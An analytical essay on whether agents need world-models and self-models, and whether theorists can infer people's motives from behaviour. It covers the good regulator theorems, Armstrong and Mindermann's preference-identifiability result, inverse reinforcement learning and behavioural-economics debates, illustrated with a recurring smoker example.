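Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, claimed to show that making a model, previously considered optional, is necessary for good regulation. They inferred that the brain, which regulates its owner's survival, must learn by forming models of its environment.

A regulator is anything that responds to disturbances to control some outcome. For example, a thermostat might keep a room at 20 degrees by running a heater at full power in cold weather, at half power in mild weather and not at all in hot weather. Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible. Entropy is zero when the outcome is always the same, and higher when outcomes are more varied.

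Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest optimal regulator always responds to a given state of the system in the same way. Suppose that in mild weather a thermostat sometimes ran the heating at half power and sometimes at full power, making the room 20 degrees at some times and 24 at others. The temperature would vary less if the thermostat always used the setting that produces whichever temperature is already more common. An optimal thermostat therefore never produces two temperatures in the same weather. If two settings produce the same temperature, the simplest optimal thermostat uses only one of them. The weather then determines the setting, which for Conant and Ashby makes the thermostat a model of the weather.

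Wentworth (2021) says in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that Conant and Ashby's paper may have the most misleading title and summary he has seen on a mathematical paper. The proof gives the regulator direct access to the system's state, so it has nothing to infer. If a room is so well insulated that the weather makes no difference, a thermostat that does nothing is optimal, and it would still count as a model of the weather. By the theorem's standard, a thermostat that holds the room at exactly 50 degrees is as good as one that holds it at 20. Conant and Ashby admit that other regulators may do just as well without being models, though they call these "unnecessarily complex".

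Wentworth gives conditions under which a regulator must store a model. Suppose that in the morning a woman hears the chance of rain, but she learns only in the afternoon what she has to decide. If enough different decisions might come up, any two different forecasts will call for different choices in at least one of them, so she has to remember the forecast itself. If remembering takes effort, she should remember nothing else. But if the only decision that could come up is whether to carry an umbrella, and she carries one whenever the chance of rain is above 30 per cent, she needs to remember only whether the forecast was above 30 per cent.

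In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) change what it means to have a model and prove a version of the theorem that covers every good regulator. Suppose a thermostat has to keep a room between 19 and 22 degrees. It turns the heater on at 19 and off at 22, and the room warms or cools by one degree a minute. The room is between 19 and 21 degrees when the heater is on, and between 20 and 22 when it is off. An observer can treat these ranges as the thermostat's beliefs, which change with each reading as a reasoner's would, except that the thermostat forgets the exact temperature.

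An observer can always interpret a good regulator in this way, but the interpretation may be trivial. A doorstop, for example, has only one state, so the belief an observer attributes to it never changes. Virgo and colleagues think the model belongs to the observer as much as to the regulator. Their theorem also covers agents that regulate themselves, such as an animal keeping its body at the right temperature, but even then the model is of the animal's surroundings, so this kind of self-control doesn't require a self-model.

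### What low regret requires

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an observer can work out how an agent's environment behaves from the agent's choices, provided the agent performs well enough across many goals. Each goal has up to n steps, and the agent's chance of achieving it must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance, where δ is a limit on the agent's regret.

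For example, suppose an observer wants to know how often a lift comes when a robot presses the button. He asks the robot to press it ten times and, for each value of k, lets it choose between the goal that the lift comes at most k times and the goal that it comes more than k times. A capable robot chooses the more likely goal. If it prefers "more than k" for every k up to 6 and "at most k" from 7 onwards, the observer can infer, without looking at the lift, that it probably comes about 70 per cent of the time.

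Longer tasks make the estimate more precise. If P is the true probability, the error is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Suppose P is 0.5. If the agent always does as well as possible, the error is at most 0.1 when n is 51 and at most 0.05 when n is 201. If the agent is guaranteed only half the best possible success rate, n must be 101 to keep the error within 0.1. Richens and colleagues also tested a simpler version of their method in a simulated world with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, but the method still recovered fairly accurate models when average regret was low.

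The theorem doesn't show that the agent uses this information to plan, or that it knows it in any deeper sense. It also doesn't apply to an agent that only pursues goals it can reach with its next action. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's choices need not narrow down the probabilities at all, even if it always chooses perfectly. For example, it can pick the more reliable of two lifts without registering how reliable either is.

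Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, gets related results from weaker assumptions. The agent may act partly at random, may see only part of its environment, and has to do well only on average. (*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) also addresses such agents.) Nayebi treats prediction as betting. The agent bets for or against an event, and the margin m is the distance between the event's probability and one half. The better bet succeeds with probability ½ + m. If the agent makes the wrong bet with probability w, its regret is

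δ = w × 4m / (1 + 2m)

Suppose the event has a 75 per cent chance of happening, so the margin is 0.25. An agent that always bets on it succeeds 75 per cent of the time. An agent with a regret of 5 per cent succeeds 0.95 × 75 = 71.25 per cent of the time and, by the formula, bets wrongly 7.5 per cent of the time. If the event had a 55 per cent chance, an agent with the same regret could bet wrongly 27.5 per cent of the time, because each wrong bet would lower its chance of success by less.

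The lemma also shows when an agent needs memory. Suppose two histories are equally common and lead to situations that look the same, but the event has a 75 per cent chance after one and a 25 per cent chance after the other. An agent that can't remember which history it had will succeed 50 per cent of the time, when it could have succeeded 75 per cent of the time. That is a regret of one-third, so any agent with lower regret must retain something that distinguishes the two histories.

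But the tasks force the agent to make only the distinctions they test. If the event has a 60 per cent chance after one history and a 90 per cent chance after the other, the agent should bet on it in both cases and can treat the two histories alike. The difference would matter only if the tasks included a choice such as betting on the event or entering a lottery with a 75 per cent chance of winning.

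### What the smoker has to know

These theorems concern models of the environment. We can extend the reasoning to motives if we treat a person's future conduct as another fact that affects the results of her present choices. This inference goes beyond the proofs.

To decide on Monday whether to pay for a commitment, the smoker needs to know only whether her present bias β will be above or below 0.75 on Tuesday. She would need a more accurate self-model for a wider range of decisions. Suppose abstaining always causes her 6 units of discomfort, but the later benefits are worth 8 in one case, 9 in another and 12 in a third. She will abstain without a commitment only if β is above 6/8 (0.75) in the first case, 6/9 (about 0.67) in the second and 6/12 (0.5) in the third. To know when she needs a commitment, she must know which of these thresholds β exceeds. Her β is 0.6, so any estimate between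 0.5 and 0.67 is good enough.

A smoker needs to know why she smokes only if one of her decisions depends on it. Suppose that a nicotine patch has a 75 per cent chance of stopping her if she smokes for the nicotine, but only a 25 per cent chance if she smokes for a colleague's company. A daily walk with the colleague has a 25 per cent chance in the first case and a 75 per cent chance in the second. She could have learned which motive is stronger from how much she smoked while he was on holiday. If she has forgotten how much that was, and the two motives are equally likely, her best chance of stopping is 50 per cent. Remembering would have given her a 75 per cent chance, so her regret, the share of that chance she loses, is one-third.

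Even then she wouldn't have to put her motive into words. She might remember only that smoking was less fun that week, feel drawn to the walk, and choose correctly.

Nayebi comes closest to discussing motives in a result about tasks from changing regimes. If a regime change reverses the right bet without changing anything the agent can currently see, the agent's memory must track the regime. Nayebi compares this kind of memory to emotions and to the bodily signals that keep an animal's condition stable. But an animal can search for food because it is hungry without representing that it is hungry.

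Some tasks depend on facts about the agent itself. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) proposes AI systems that model themselves, partly so that they can judge the value of increasing their own computing resources. This requires a model of what the system could do with the resources, but a person needn't be able to read that model.

The argument from control therefore supports at most the claim that acting well requires sensitivity to the motives that affect one's decisions. It gives no reason to expect a legible self-model.

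### Plans

The case for legibility begins with planning. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that people with limited time to think need to settle some questions in advance. Suppose a man decides in March to go to a friend's wedding in June. He can leave the details for later, but he already has a reason to look up trains and to turn down a conference on the same day. He can also stop wondering whether to go. He would lose much of this benefit if he reopened the question every morning.

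To plan in this way, he has to represent what he will do explicitly enough to reason from it. He can't choose a train from a vague sense that June will be busy. An explicit forecast also lets him tell his friend that he is coming, so that she can order his dinner. Planning therefore gives him a good reason to forecast his own conduct explicitly, but less reason to have an explicit account of his motives, because he can book the train without one.

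Motives matter more when plans have to change. If a man has planned a trip by train and a strike stops the trains, whether he should spend nine hours on a coach instead depends on why he wanted to go. If he mainly hoped to see some old classmates, he could wait for a reunion in August. He might realize this by imagining the coach journey and noticing his reluctance, but if he has told a classmate his reason, the classmate can suggest the reunion.

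J. David Velleman connects self-knowledge closely with action in *Practical Reflection* (1989). He imagines a person walking up Fifth Avenue who suddenly realises that he doesn't know what he is doing, and stops. Velleman thinks people want to understand what they are doing while they do it, which gives them a reason to do what they expect to do and can explain. On this view, when a woman decides to go for a walk at four o'clock, she comes to expect that she will, and her desire to understand herself helps make the expectation true.

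On Velleman's view, a person needs some idea of her motives to act intentionally, since a walk makes little sense to her unless she has some idea why she would take one. His example is a man who stops walking because he has forgotten where he is going. A simpler explanation is that forgetting his destination gives the man a good reason to stop, even if he has no interest in understanding himself. Understanding oneself also doesn't always help one act well, since a smoker who expects to give in, and knows why, finds that her next cigarette makes sense to her.

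### Living up to what one says

The philosopher Victoria McGeer argues that when people say what they want, they both report a fact about themselves and invite others to expect certain conduct from them, and to criticise them if it doesn't follow. Suppose the smoker tells her colleagues that she is quitting because she wants to go running with her daughter. They no longer offer her cigarettes, they ask how the running is going, and they will expect an explanation if she lights one.

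Tadeusz Zawidzki develops a similar idea in *Mindshaping* (2013). He argues that people cooperate by making themselves and each other easier to predict, through imitation, teaching and shared norms, more than by guessing one another's hidden thoughts. A person is a better partner if she explains her conduct in familiar terms and then acts as others would expect from her explanation.

This is a much stronger argument for an account of one's motives that others can understand, because nobody can hold the smoker to an unease she feels on certain afternoons. But colleagues who have known her for ten years can predict a good deal from her record. A stated motive is more useful to people who have just met her, or who want to know what she would do in a new situation.

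A self-model that shapes a person also needs a different test from one that describes her. If the smoker says she smokes mainly under stress, her past record can show that she is wrong. If she says she is someone who doesn't smoke at work, this may be false of last month but true of next month, partly because she said it. Suppose she would otherwise get through 40 per cent of working days without smoking, and telling her colleagues raises this to 80 per cent. "I'll probably get through today" is then true only if she has told them.

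Such a self-model can make only some of its claims true. If she says that she never smokes at work, she will still be wrong one day in five. She may also live up to what she says and still be wrong about her motives. Perhaps she believes that she stopped for her daughter's sake, when she really stopped because she would be ashamed if her colleagues saw her smoking. Her account then predicts her conduct at the office quite well, but it may fail on holiday, where none of them can see her.

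### Reasons made up afterwards

Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, argues that even motives people invent after acting can be useful. Rationalising, in his sense, means making up the beliefs and desires that would have made an action rational, and people often then adopt them as their own. Cushman calls the result a useful fiction. It is a fiction because reasoning didn't produce the action, but it can be useful because the habits, instincts and social norms that did may contain information that the person has never been able to reason with.

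Suppose a cook always rinses rice because her mother did. When a guest asks why, she says that rinsing makes the grains less sticky. This is true, though it isn't why she does it, and now she can use it. The next time she makes rice pudding, she leaves the rice unrinsed.

Rationalising can also do harm. If the smoker tells herself that she smokes because it helps her concentrate, she may start planning cigarettes before difficult meetings. An invented reason improves later decisions only if the habit it explains was already a fairly good guide and the reason is a good guess at what makes the habit work. A family recipe is more likely to meet the first condition than an addiction is. The students in Wilson and Schooler's jam experiment made worse judgments after writing down their reasons.

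*The rationale of rationalization* (2020) broadly accepts the idea of a useful fiction but says it is unclear how useful the fiction is and whether beliefs and desires are themselves fictional. If they are, the cook's invented reason may be no more fictional than the reasons people give for actions they thought about beforehand.

Rationalising may also have a social use, by making people more predictable to their partners. An invented reason can do this even if it is a poor guess about the world, as long as the person keeps acting on it.

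### Doing well without stated motives

Animals do many things well without being able to state a motive. In Conant and Ashby's example, when ice-cold air blows past a cow, the temperature in her brain rises without falling first, because her nervous system detects the cold at her skin and responds before her blood can cool. People rely on habits in a similar way when they type or drive a familiar route. In 1991, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that intelligent behaviour in general could arise without explicit representations of the world. The theorem of Richens and colleagues counts against this for agents that can handle many long and varied tasks, if a model hidden in an agent's choices counts as a representation. But the theorem still allows for habits, and it doesn't require anyone to state anything.

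Cooperation doesn't always require stated motives either, since ants and bees cooperate on a large scale without them. People have more use for stated motives because they keep making new arrangements, often with strangers, that neither side has habits for.

The philosopher Galen Strawson argues against a more ambitious view of self-knowledge in *Against Narrativity* (2004). He rejects two claims common among philosophers and psychologists: that people experience their lives as stories, and that they must do so to live well. He describes himself as "Episodic", meaning that he has little sense that the self he is now was there in the past and will be there in the future, and he thinks people like him can live good lives. He also thinks people tend to alter their past when they retell it, so those who do so often may understand themselves less well.

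Strawson relies heavily on his own experience and that of writers he considers similar, and people's reports about their own minds are not always accurate. Still, a single person who lives well without a life story would refute the claim that everyone needs one. Such a person wouldn't refute Bratman, because a legible self-model can consist of a few sentences about the next three months. Someone with no sense of his life as a story can still book a train to Leeds and tell a friend why he is going.

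### When conduct and self-assessment disagree

The smoker who announces her motive and then tries to live up to it changes her conduct to fit her account of herself. This is a good policy only if her account is the better guide when the two conflict. In *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, Agolli (2026) argues that the conflict alone can't show which is better. The paper is about beliefs, mainly those of AI systems. Agolli asks whether agents should always give up conclusions that they judge themselves unjustified in holding.

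In Agolli's main example, a generally reliable critic has warned an agent about 1,000 of its conclusions, and only 100 of them rest on sound reasoning. An internal signal is present for 95 of those 100 and for 45 of the other 900, and the agent keeps a conclusion only when the signal is present. If each sound conclusion it keeps counts as +1 and each unsound one as −1, the agent scores 95 − 45 = 50.

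The agent's self-assessment can't use this signal and uses another clue instead. It classifies 920 of the 1,000 conclusions correctly, but it rejects 101 of the 140 that the agent keeps, and 57 of those 101 are sound. If the agent always deferred to its self-assessment, it would drop all 101, and its score would fall to 37. A self-assessment can therefore be right 92 per cent of the time and still be wrong in most of the cases where it would change what the agent does.

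With other numbers, the agent should defer to its self-assessment. Agolli describes two groups of 1,000 cases. In each group, the agent keeps 140 conclusions that its self-assessment rejects, of which 95 are sound in one group and 45 in the other. An observer who saw only the conflicts couldn't tell the groups apart, but giving up the conclusions would lower the score by 50 in the first group and raise it by 50 in the second.

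The agent can still use a conflict to decide which conclusions to check. In the main example, 44 of the 101 disputed conclusions are unsound, compared with one of the 39 that the agent keeps and its self-assessment approves. Checking the disputed ones is worthwhile if it takes little enough effort. The example shows what is possible and does not describe any existing system. It requires a signal that tracks the soundness of the agent's reasoning, and Agolli says that no study has measured one.

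By analogy, a person whose conduct doesn't fit her stated motives may need to correct either one. If the smoker says she goes outside for the nicotine but goes only when her colleague does, she should probably revise her account. If she says she wants to stop but keeps smoking, she may be wrong about what she wants, or she may be right and need help with her conduct. She could learn more by going outside with her colleague for a week without her cigarettes. If she hardly misses them, she was mistaken about why she smoked, and stopping may be easier than she thought.

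## Whether a theorist must give the agent simple motives

A theorist who only wants to predict when the smoker will light a cigarette may not need to give her any motives. With a long enough record of what she does at each hour and price, he could predict this from the record alone. He needs motives if he wants to say what is good for her. He then has to infer what she wants from what she does, and her behaviour alone doesn't determine how he should do that.

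### Three ways to split one record

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward function and a planner. The reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation. The planner turns the reward function into behaviour, and contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The theorist sees only the behaviour and has to infer both. They make this as easy as possible by assuming the theorist already knows what the person would do in every situation.

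Suppose the smoker smokes on every break at work and never smokes at home. At least three splits fit:

| Split | Reward | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 for smoking at work or abstaining at home, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the highest reward |
| Reversed | −1 for smoking at work or abstaining at home, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the lowest reward |
| Fixed | 0 for everything | Smokes at work and abstains at home, whatever the reward |

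In the first split she always gets what she wants, in the second she always gets what she least wants, and in the third she wants nothing. A friend who believed the first split would bring cigarettes to her office, while one who believed the second would hide them.

Watching her for longer won't help, because all three splits predict the same behavior in every situation. Other kinds of ambiguity are easier to deal with. If the theorist knew that she was rational, but not whether she went outside for nicotine or for company, he could find out by watching what she did when her colleague was away. It wouldn't matter if he couldn't tell whether her rewards were 1 and 0 or 2 and 0, since both rank her options in the same order.

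Any reward function fits any behaviour, because the planner may ignore the reward. So whatever someone does to try to help the agent, some reward function that fits the agent's behaviour would make the helper's regret at least half the maximum possible.

### Why the simplest split needn't be the right one

Scientists often choose the simplest of the theories that fit the same data. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't work for inferring an agent's motives from its behavior. They measure the complexity of a split between the agent's motives and its way of acting on them by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the split.

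Suppose the shortest program that produces the smoker's behaviour has 10,000 lines. Any program that produces a split can be extended to produce her behaviour by running the planner on the reward. If this takes 50 more lines, no split can have a program shorter than 9,950 lines. Similarly, the program that produces her behaviour can be extended to produce any of the three splits in the table with a few more lines. For the rational split, these lines define a reward of 1 for whatever she does and 0 for everything else. If each split takes at most 50 extra lines, none of the three needs more than 10,050, so they are all about as simple as a split can be.

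A second result is more awkward because it applies even if the right split is very simple. Putting a minus sign in front of both the reward and the planner gives a new split that fits the same behaviour and is almost exactly as simple, but in which the smoker wants the opposite of what she really wants.

These results depend on the programming language, since someone could invent one in which the right split is written as a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a language in which operations such as adding a minus sign take little code, as in ordinary languages.

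They also conjecture that the right split is more complex than the three in the table, mainly because a sensible split has to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect was apparently stronger for chocolate than for wine. A complete record of behaviour would include this effect but wouldn't show whether it was a mistake or an odd taste. People from different cultures may disagree about what counts as a mistake, and even one person may change their mind from day to day.

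To get any further, the theorist needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, about what people are likely to want or what counts as acting sensibly. He might assume that people get what they want more often than chance would allow, which rules out the reversed split, or that regret is usually a sign of a mistake. When the smoker says she regrets a cigarette, that is just more behaviour, and the reversed smoker would say it too. It becomes evidence about her motives only once the theorist assumes something about what regret means. People often agree when they judge each other's wants and mistakes, and Armstrong and Mindermann infer that they must share assumptions of this kind, which they can't have learned from observation alone.

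The theorem is about behaviour, so a theorist who could look inside the agent might do better. If a program kept a list of rewards in one file and the code that searched for the highest reward in another, anyone who read both would have good reason to prefer the rational split. The parts of a brain aren't labelled, though, so a neuroscientist would have to decide which activity counted as a reward.

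Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring rewards from behaviour. Researchers usually assume that people are rational apart from random errors, so a mistake that someone repeats every day looks like something she wants. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the standard assumptions are wrong in most applications, and examines how wrong they can be before the inferred rewards become inaccurate. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works out exactly how much ambiguity remains and which errors are harmless for several popular models of behaviour. It concludes that nobody will ever remove both problems completely, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

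### Inferring motives and mistakes together

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) make progress by allowing only certain kinds of mistake. Their program models many imaginary people, each with her own utilities, beliefs, strength of discounting and tendency to act at random. Each person either doesn't discount, discounts and is naive about it, or discounts and is sophisticated about it. The program calculates how likely each would be to do what the real person did, then uses Bayes' rule to infer which of them the real person probably resembles.

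The people in their examples are looking for lunch. Alice walks towards a vegetarian café but goes into a donut shop on the way. Suppose a donut is worth 10 to her when she eats it and −10 one step later, while the vegetarian meal is worth 4 and then another 4. She divides the value of anything d steps away by 1 + d. (Evans and colleagues multiply d by a constant, here 1, that sets how strongly she discounts.) When she sets out, the donut shop is three steps away and the café five. The donut is worth 10/4 − 10/5 = 0.5 and the café 4/6 + 4/7 = 1.24, so she heads for the café. At the door of the donut shop, the donut is worth 10 − 10/2 = 5 and the café, two steps away, is worth 4/3 + 4/4 = 2.33, so she goes in.

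To choose a route, the program predicts what Alice will do at that door by running her decision procedure again from there. If she is naive, the program keeps counting delays from where she is now, so it compares 0.5 with 1.24 and predicts that she will walk past. If she is sophisticated, it restarts the count from zero at the door, compares 5 with 2.33, and predicts that she will go in.

Beth has the same tastes as Alice but is sophisticated, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. The café is seven steps away by this route and worth 4/8 + 4/9 = 0.94, which is still better than the donut. Alice's and Beth's self-models differ only in whether the program adds to the delay or resets it.

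From Alice's route, the program infers that she either acts very randomly or is naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the donut shop, because she set out for it, but not by enough to resist the donuts. In another example, a person chose the donut shop twice and the café once, when she took Beth's detour. The program put the probability that she preferred the café at 0.59. A version that couldn't represent present bias inferred that she preferred donuts and could explain the detour only as a random error.

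Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with people's judgements in three experiments. In the first, 120 people learned that the person knew the area and had gone to the café before. They rated several explanations of her route, and the highest-rated were that Alice gave in to temptation and that Beth avoided it. In the second, 71 people were told less and wrote their own explanations. Many suggested false beliefs or simple preferences, such as not knowing that a nearer donut shop was open. The program's three best explanations for each route were the same as the participants'.

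The third experiment, in which 50 people saw the person who chose donuts twice, is less convincing. Fifty-four per cent of them thought she preferred the café, and the program put the probability of that at 0.59, but a share of people isn't directly comparable to one observer's probability. If all 50 had guessed at random, a majority at least that large for the café would have turned up about one time in three. The result does count against the idea that people simply assume someone prefers whatever she chooses most often.

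Agreement with human judges shows that the program shares some of their assumptions, but those assumptions may be wrong. Evans and colleagues say that finding another standard is a priority. They also point out that a model could accurately predict the behaviour of a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit, and still be wrong about that person's values.

### Doing without motives

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who devised the model of temptation in which resisting takes effort, think that economists can ignore this problem. In *The Case for Mindless Economics*, they argue that an economic model should predict what people choose when their options or incentives change, and that psychologists should study how people choose. In their view, evidence from psychology may suggest ideas to economists, but it can't refute a model that isn't meant to describe the mind. The blog Noahpinion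 (2015) interprets them as particularly opposing the use of psychology to test economic models and to set new standards of welfare, such as happiness.

Their position is strongest when two theories of the mind predict the same choices, as the β–δ and dual-self models can about which days a smoker smokes. Evidence from a brain scan favouring one theory wouldn't then change forecasts of cigarette sales. The two models disagree about commitment, so an economist can test them by offering the smoker a way to commit.

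An economist writing for Econlib (2006) agreed that findings in one field can't contradict a field that studies something else, but complained that Gul and Pesendorfer separate economics from psychology almost by definition. In practice, the two are hard to separate. Carrera and colleagues estimated how well gym members understood their own present bias partly by asking them how often they expected to go. Although these forecasts aren't choices in Gul and Pesendorfer's sense, they helped explain choices, so economists who want to predict choices have little reason to ignore them.

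Welfare is even harder to handle without psychology. Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Choices, situations, and happiness*, argue that choices alone can never show which situations make people better off, even with unlimited data on perfectly rational people. Suppose a woman takes candy whenever she can have either candy or an apple, but would be happier with only apples available because she wouldn't crave the candy. Her choice of candy doesn't reveal this. Gul and Pesendorfer's own model allows for such a person, but a theorist using it can conclude that she is better off without the candy only by also assuming something about her welfare that her choices don't show.

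Gul and Pesendorfer could accept this, because they don't think economists should act as therapists. In their view, economists should study how people with given aims behave and how institutions serve those aims, and leave it to others to improve the aims. Their position is consistent, but an economist who follows it can't tell a government whether a policy would protect people from their own bad choices.

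### A rational agent inside the person

Many behavioural economists want to advise governments about people's mistakes. In *Nudge*, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein describe bad decisions as ones people wouldn't have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. A theorist who accepts this tries to remove the mistakes and recover the underlying preferences. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped in a faulty psychological shell, when nobody has explained how that inner agent would think or shown that it exists.

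Sometimes people's choices conflict, but nothing shows which choice is the mistake. In one experiment, students choosing between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who had been given the mug and could sell it back valued it at $7.12. The difference looks irrational, but it doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

Their main argument concerns Joe, who takes either cake or fruit in a cafeteria, depending on which is displayed more prominently. They imagine SuperReasoner, a version of Joe with the same feelings but no limits of attention, information, intelligence or self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how the cake would affect his health and how much he would enjoy it. He may still have no view about how much enjoyment is worth how much health, because no rule of logic settles it. If so, he makes no error by following his inclination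 and taking whichever is more prominent. If even SuperReasoner's choice depends on the display, Joe has no hidden preference for the cafeteria to discover.

Hausman (2016) questions this critique in *On the Econ within*. According to a reply by Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), *‘On the Econ within’*, he thinks we can attribute a preference for fruit to Joe without imagining an agent inside him, simply because Joe generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges.

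Infante and colleagues answer that Joe's regrets also depend on where he is. He regrets the cake when he is in front of the mirror, but if he had brought too little money to the cafeteria to buy cake, he would have regretted the fruit there. A theorist who counts only the first regret has already decided to trust Joe's judgment at the mirror over his judgment in the cafeteria. Asking Joe which moment represents his true self doesn't help, because his answer may depend on when he is asked.

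Hausman's point is stronger for the smoker than for Joe. She has said for two years that she wants to stop, presumably in many moods and places, while the urge to smoke comes and goes. Infante and colleagues allow that a model with a farsighted system and an impulsive one may be reasonable for a drug user who repeatedly tries to quit and fails. They also accept that some choices are plainly mistakes, such as paying one supplier more than another for identical electricity, because the theorist can judge them by a standard that doesn't depend on how the customer sees things.

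Even for the smoker, it isn't obvious that the more frequent wish should win. A man who thinks about his work for most of the week and about his children for an hour on Sunday doesn't necessarily care more about his work.

Infante and colleagues suggest a more modest use for consistent preferences, which they call regularisation. A model of unemployment might assume that every job seeker has one home. Some have two and some have none, so the researcher assigns each of them one address, without believing it is where they really live. An economist could similarly assign people consistent preferences, as long as he didn't claim to be correcting their errors.

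### No hidden motives to find

Infante and colleagues doubt that people have consistent preferences beneath their inconsistent choices. In *The Mind Is Flat* (2018), the psychologist Nick Chater goes further and doubts that any preferences or motives are hidden beneath those choices. He compares looking for a person's hidden motives to looking for Anna Karenina's. A reader can suggest why she acted as she did, but there are no facts about her beyond what is on the page. Chater thinks people invent their own motives in much the same way, as they need them.

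Choice blindness supports him, since people readily explain choices they never made. So does the trouble researchers have had measuring preferences. Infante and colleagues point out that decades of experiments have failed to find a neutral way of asking people what they prefer. A person may choose one option over another yet put a higher price on the one she rejected, and neither way of asking is obviously the biased one. If people stored a value for each thing and reported it imperfectly, better questions should bring their answers closer together.

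But people are often quite predictable. Morris and colleagues could fit stable weights to most people's choices between homes, and the smoker has smoked ten cigarettes a day for two years. Chater's explanation is that people improvise by remembering what they did and said before and trying to do something that fits, so habits build up without any underlying motive.

A large enough stock of precedents is hard to distinguish from a motive. Suppose the smoker follows her colleague to the canteen when it rains, and later joins his running club. If her memories of ten minutes outside with him produce all this, they have most of the effects a theorist would expect from a fondness for his company. Chater's view differs more clearly from a theory of motives when precedents conflict. If the smoker has a history of both resolutions and lapses, most theorists would ask which shows what she really wants,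 while Chater would say that the question has no answer until she makes one up.

### Motives as patterns

Daniel Dennett took a position between these in *Real Patterns* (1991). He thought motives are real in the way a pattern in data is real, because it lets someone describe the data more briefly than by listing every item. The pattern may have exceptions, and nothing in the brain has to correspond to it piece by piece.

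Suppose a theorist records whether the smoker goes out at four o'clock on each day of a year. A plain list takes 365 bits. The theorist also has the office diary, and finds that she goes out when her colleague is in the office and stays in when he isn't, with 12 exceptions. If he can state this rule in 100 bits and identify each exception in 9, his description takes 100 + 12 × 9 = 208 bits. This is shorter than the list, so by Dennett's standard her liking for company is a real pattern. With 40 exceptions, the description would take 460 bits, and the list would be shorter.

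This explains why a theorist can be right to give a smoker simple motives even if the smoker has no simple sentence in her head. It also allows two theorists to both be right. A rival might use a more complicated rule about stress, which takes 150 bits but has only six exceptions. The exceptions bring his total to 204 bits, so he has little reason to say the first theorist is wrong about the smoker.

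*The limits of unification for theory appraisal* (Nagatsu, 2011) examines a 2005 book in which the philosopher Don Ross applied this way of thinking to economics. Ross accepts that people's choices are inconsistent but wants to keep the theory that economic agents maximise utility. He therefore proposes that an economic agent may be only part of a person, so that a person with inconsistent preferences can contain several consistent agents. He thinks a good theory should explain many things with the same few principles. In his view, psychologists who add a special rule for each anomaly resemble Ptolemy's followers, who added circles to their model of the heavens whenever a planet was not where the model predicted.

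Nagatsu thinks this is unfair to the psychologists. Suppose Anne would price a banana at £1 and an apple at £2, but takes the banana when both are free. Ross would attribute her prices and her choice to different agents within her. Psychologists have proposed that people who are asked about price give more weight to whatever resembles a price. Nagatsu argues that this idea has good support from theory and experiments, so Ross can't dismiss it as ad hoc. One weakness of Ross's explanation is that a theorist who can add agents freely can fit almost any choices.

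Armstrong and Mindermann's minus signs create a deeper problem for the view that motives are patterns. "She wants company and usually gets it" is shorter than a full record of her behaviour, but so is "she hates company and usually picks what she hates". Dennett answers that explaining behaviour by motives requires us to assume that the agent is broadly rational and has the desires that a creature in its position ought to have. This excludes the reversed smoker, but the assumption is normative and doesn't follow from the brevity of the description. It also helps least when the agent isn't being rational, which may be the smoker's situation every afternoon.

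### Whether a cigarette tax helps the smoker

For the smoker with a β of 0.6, abstaining on Tuesday means 6 units of immediate discomfort and later benefits of 8, which she discounts to 4.8. Abstaining is therefore worth −1.2 to her and smoking is worth 0, so she smokes. A tax of 1.5, paid on the spot, would lower the value of smoking to −1.5, and she would abstain. Would the tax make her better off?

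One theorist says that she gains 2, because the benefits exceed the discomfort by that much when she isn't discounting them. Another says that she has no present bias and that the later benefits are worth only 4.8 to her. On this view, she smoked because she preferred to, and the tax has left her 1.2 worse off. Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy took a similar view in their 1988 theory of rational addiction. Ostapiuk (2022), in *Weakness of will. The limitations of revealed preference theory*, uses their theory as an example of how economists can keep assuming that people always choose what is best for them.

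The reversed and fixed splits give two more answers:

| Model of the smoker | Effect of a tax of 1.5 on her welfare |
|---|---|
| She is present-biased, and her calmer view counts | +2 |
| She is rational | −1.2 |
| She minimises a reversed reward | +1.2 |
| She follows a fixed policy and wants nothing | 0 |

All four models can predict the same purchases on Tuesday. In each, she smokes when the tax is below 1.2 and abstains when it is above. A government could therefore have perfect data on cigarette sales and still not know whether its tax was helping smokers.

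Other choices can distinguish the first two models. If a smoker must commit on Monday to what she will do on Tuesday, the present-biased smoker will choose to abstain and the rational one will choose to smoke. Gul and Pesendorfer can fairly claim this as a success, because the test requires no questions about her mind. But this test doesn't show whether a government should respect her Monday choice or her Tuesday choice.

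Thomas Schelling thought that this question might have no answer. Ostapiuk recounts his example of Captain Ahab, who begs his crew not to burn the stump of his leg with a hot iron. They hold him down and do it, and he is later grateful to be alive. Schelling pointed out that Ahab is no longer in pain when he gives thanks, so his gratitude doesn't prove that his life was worth the pain. Ostapiuk disagrees and sides with people's long-term intentions, arguing that following them makes people freer and more autonomous. On that view the tax helps the smoker, but the view rests on a moral argument rather than on any measurement.

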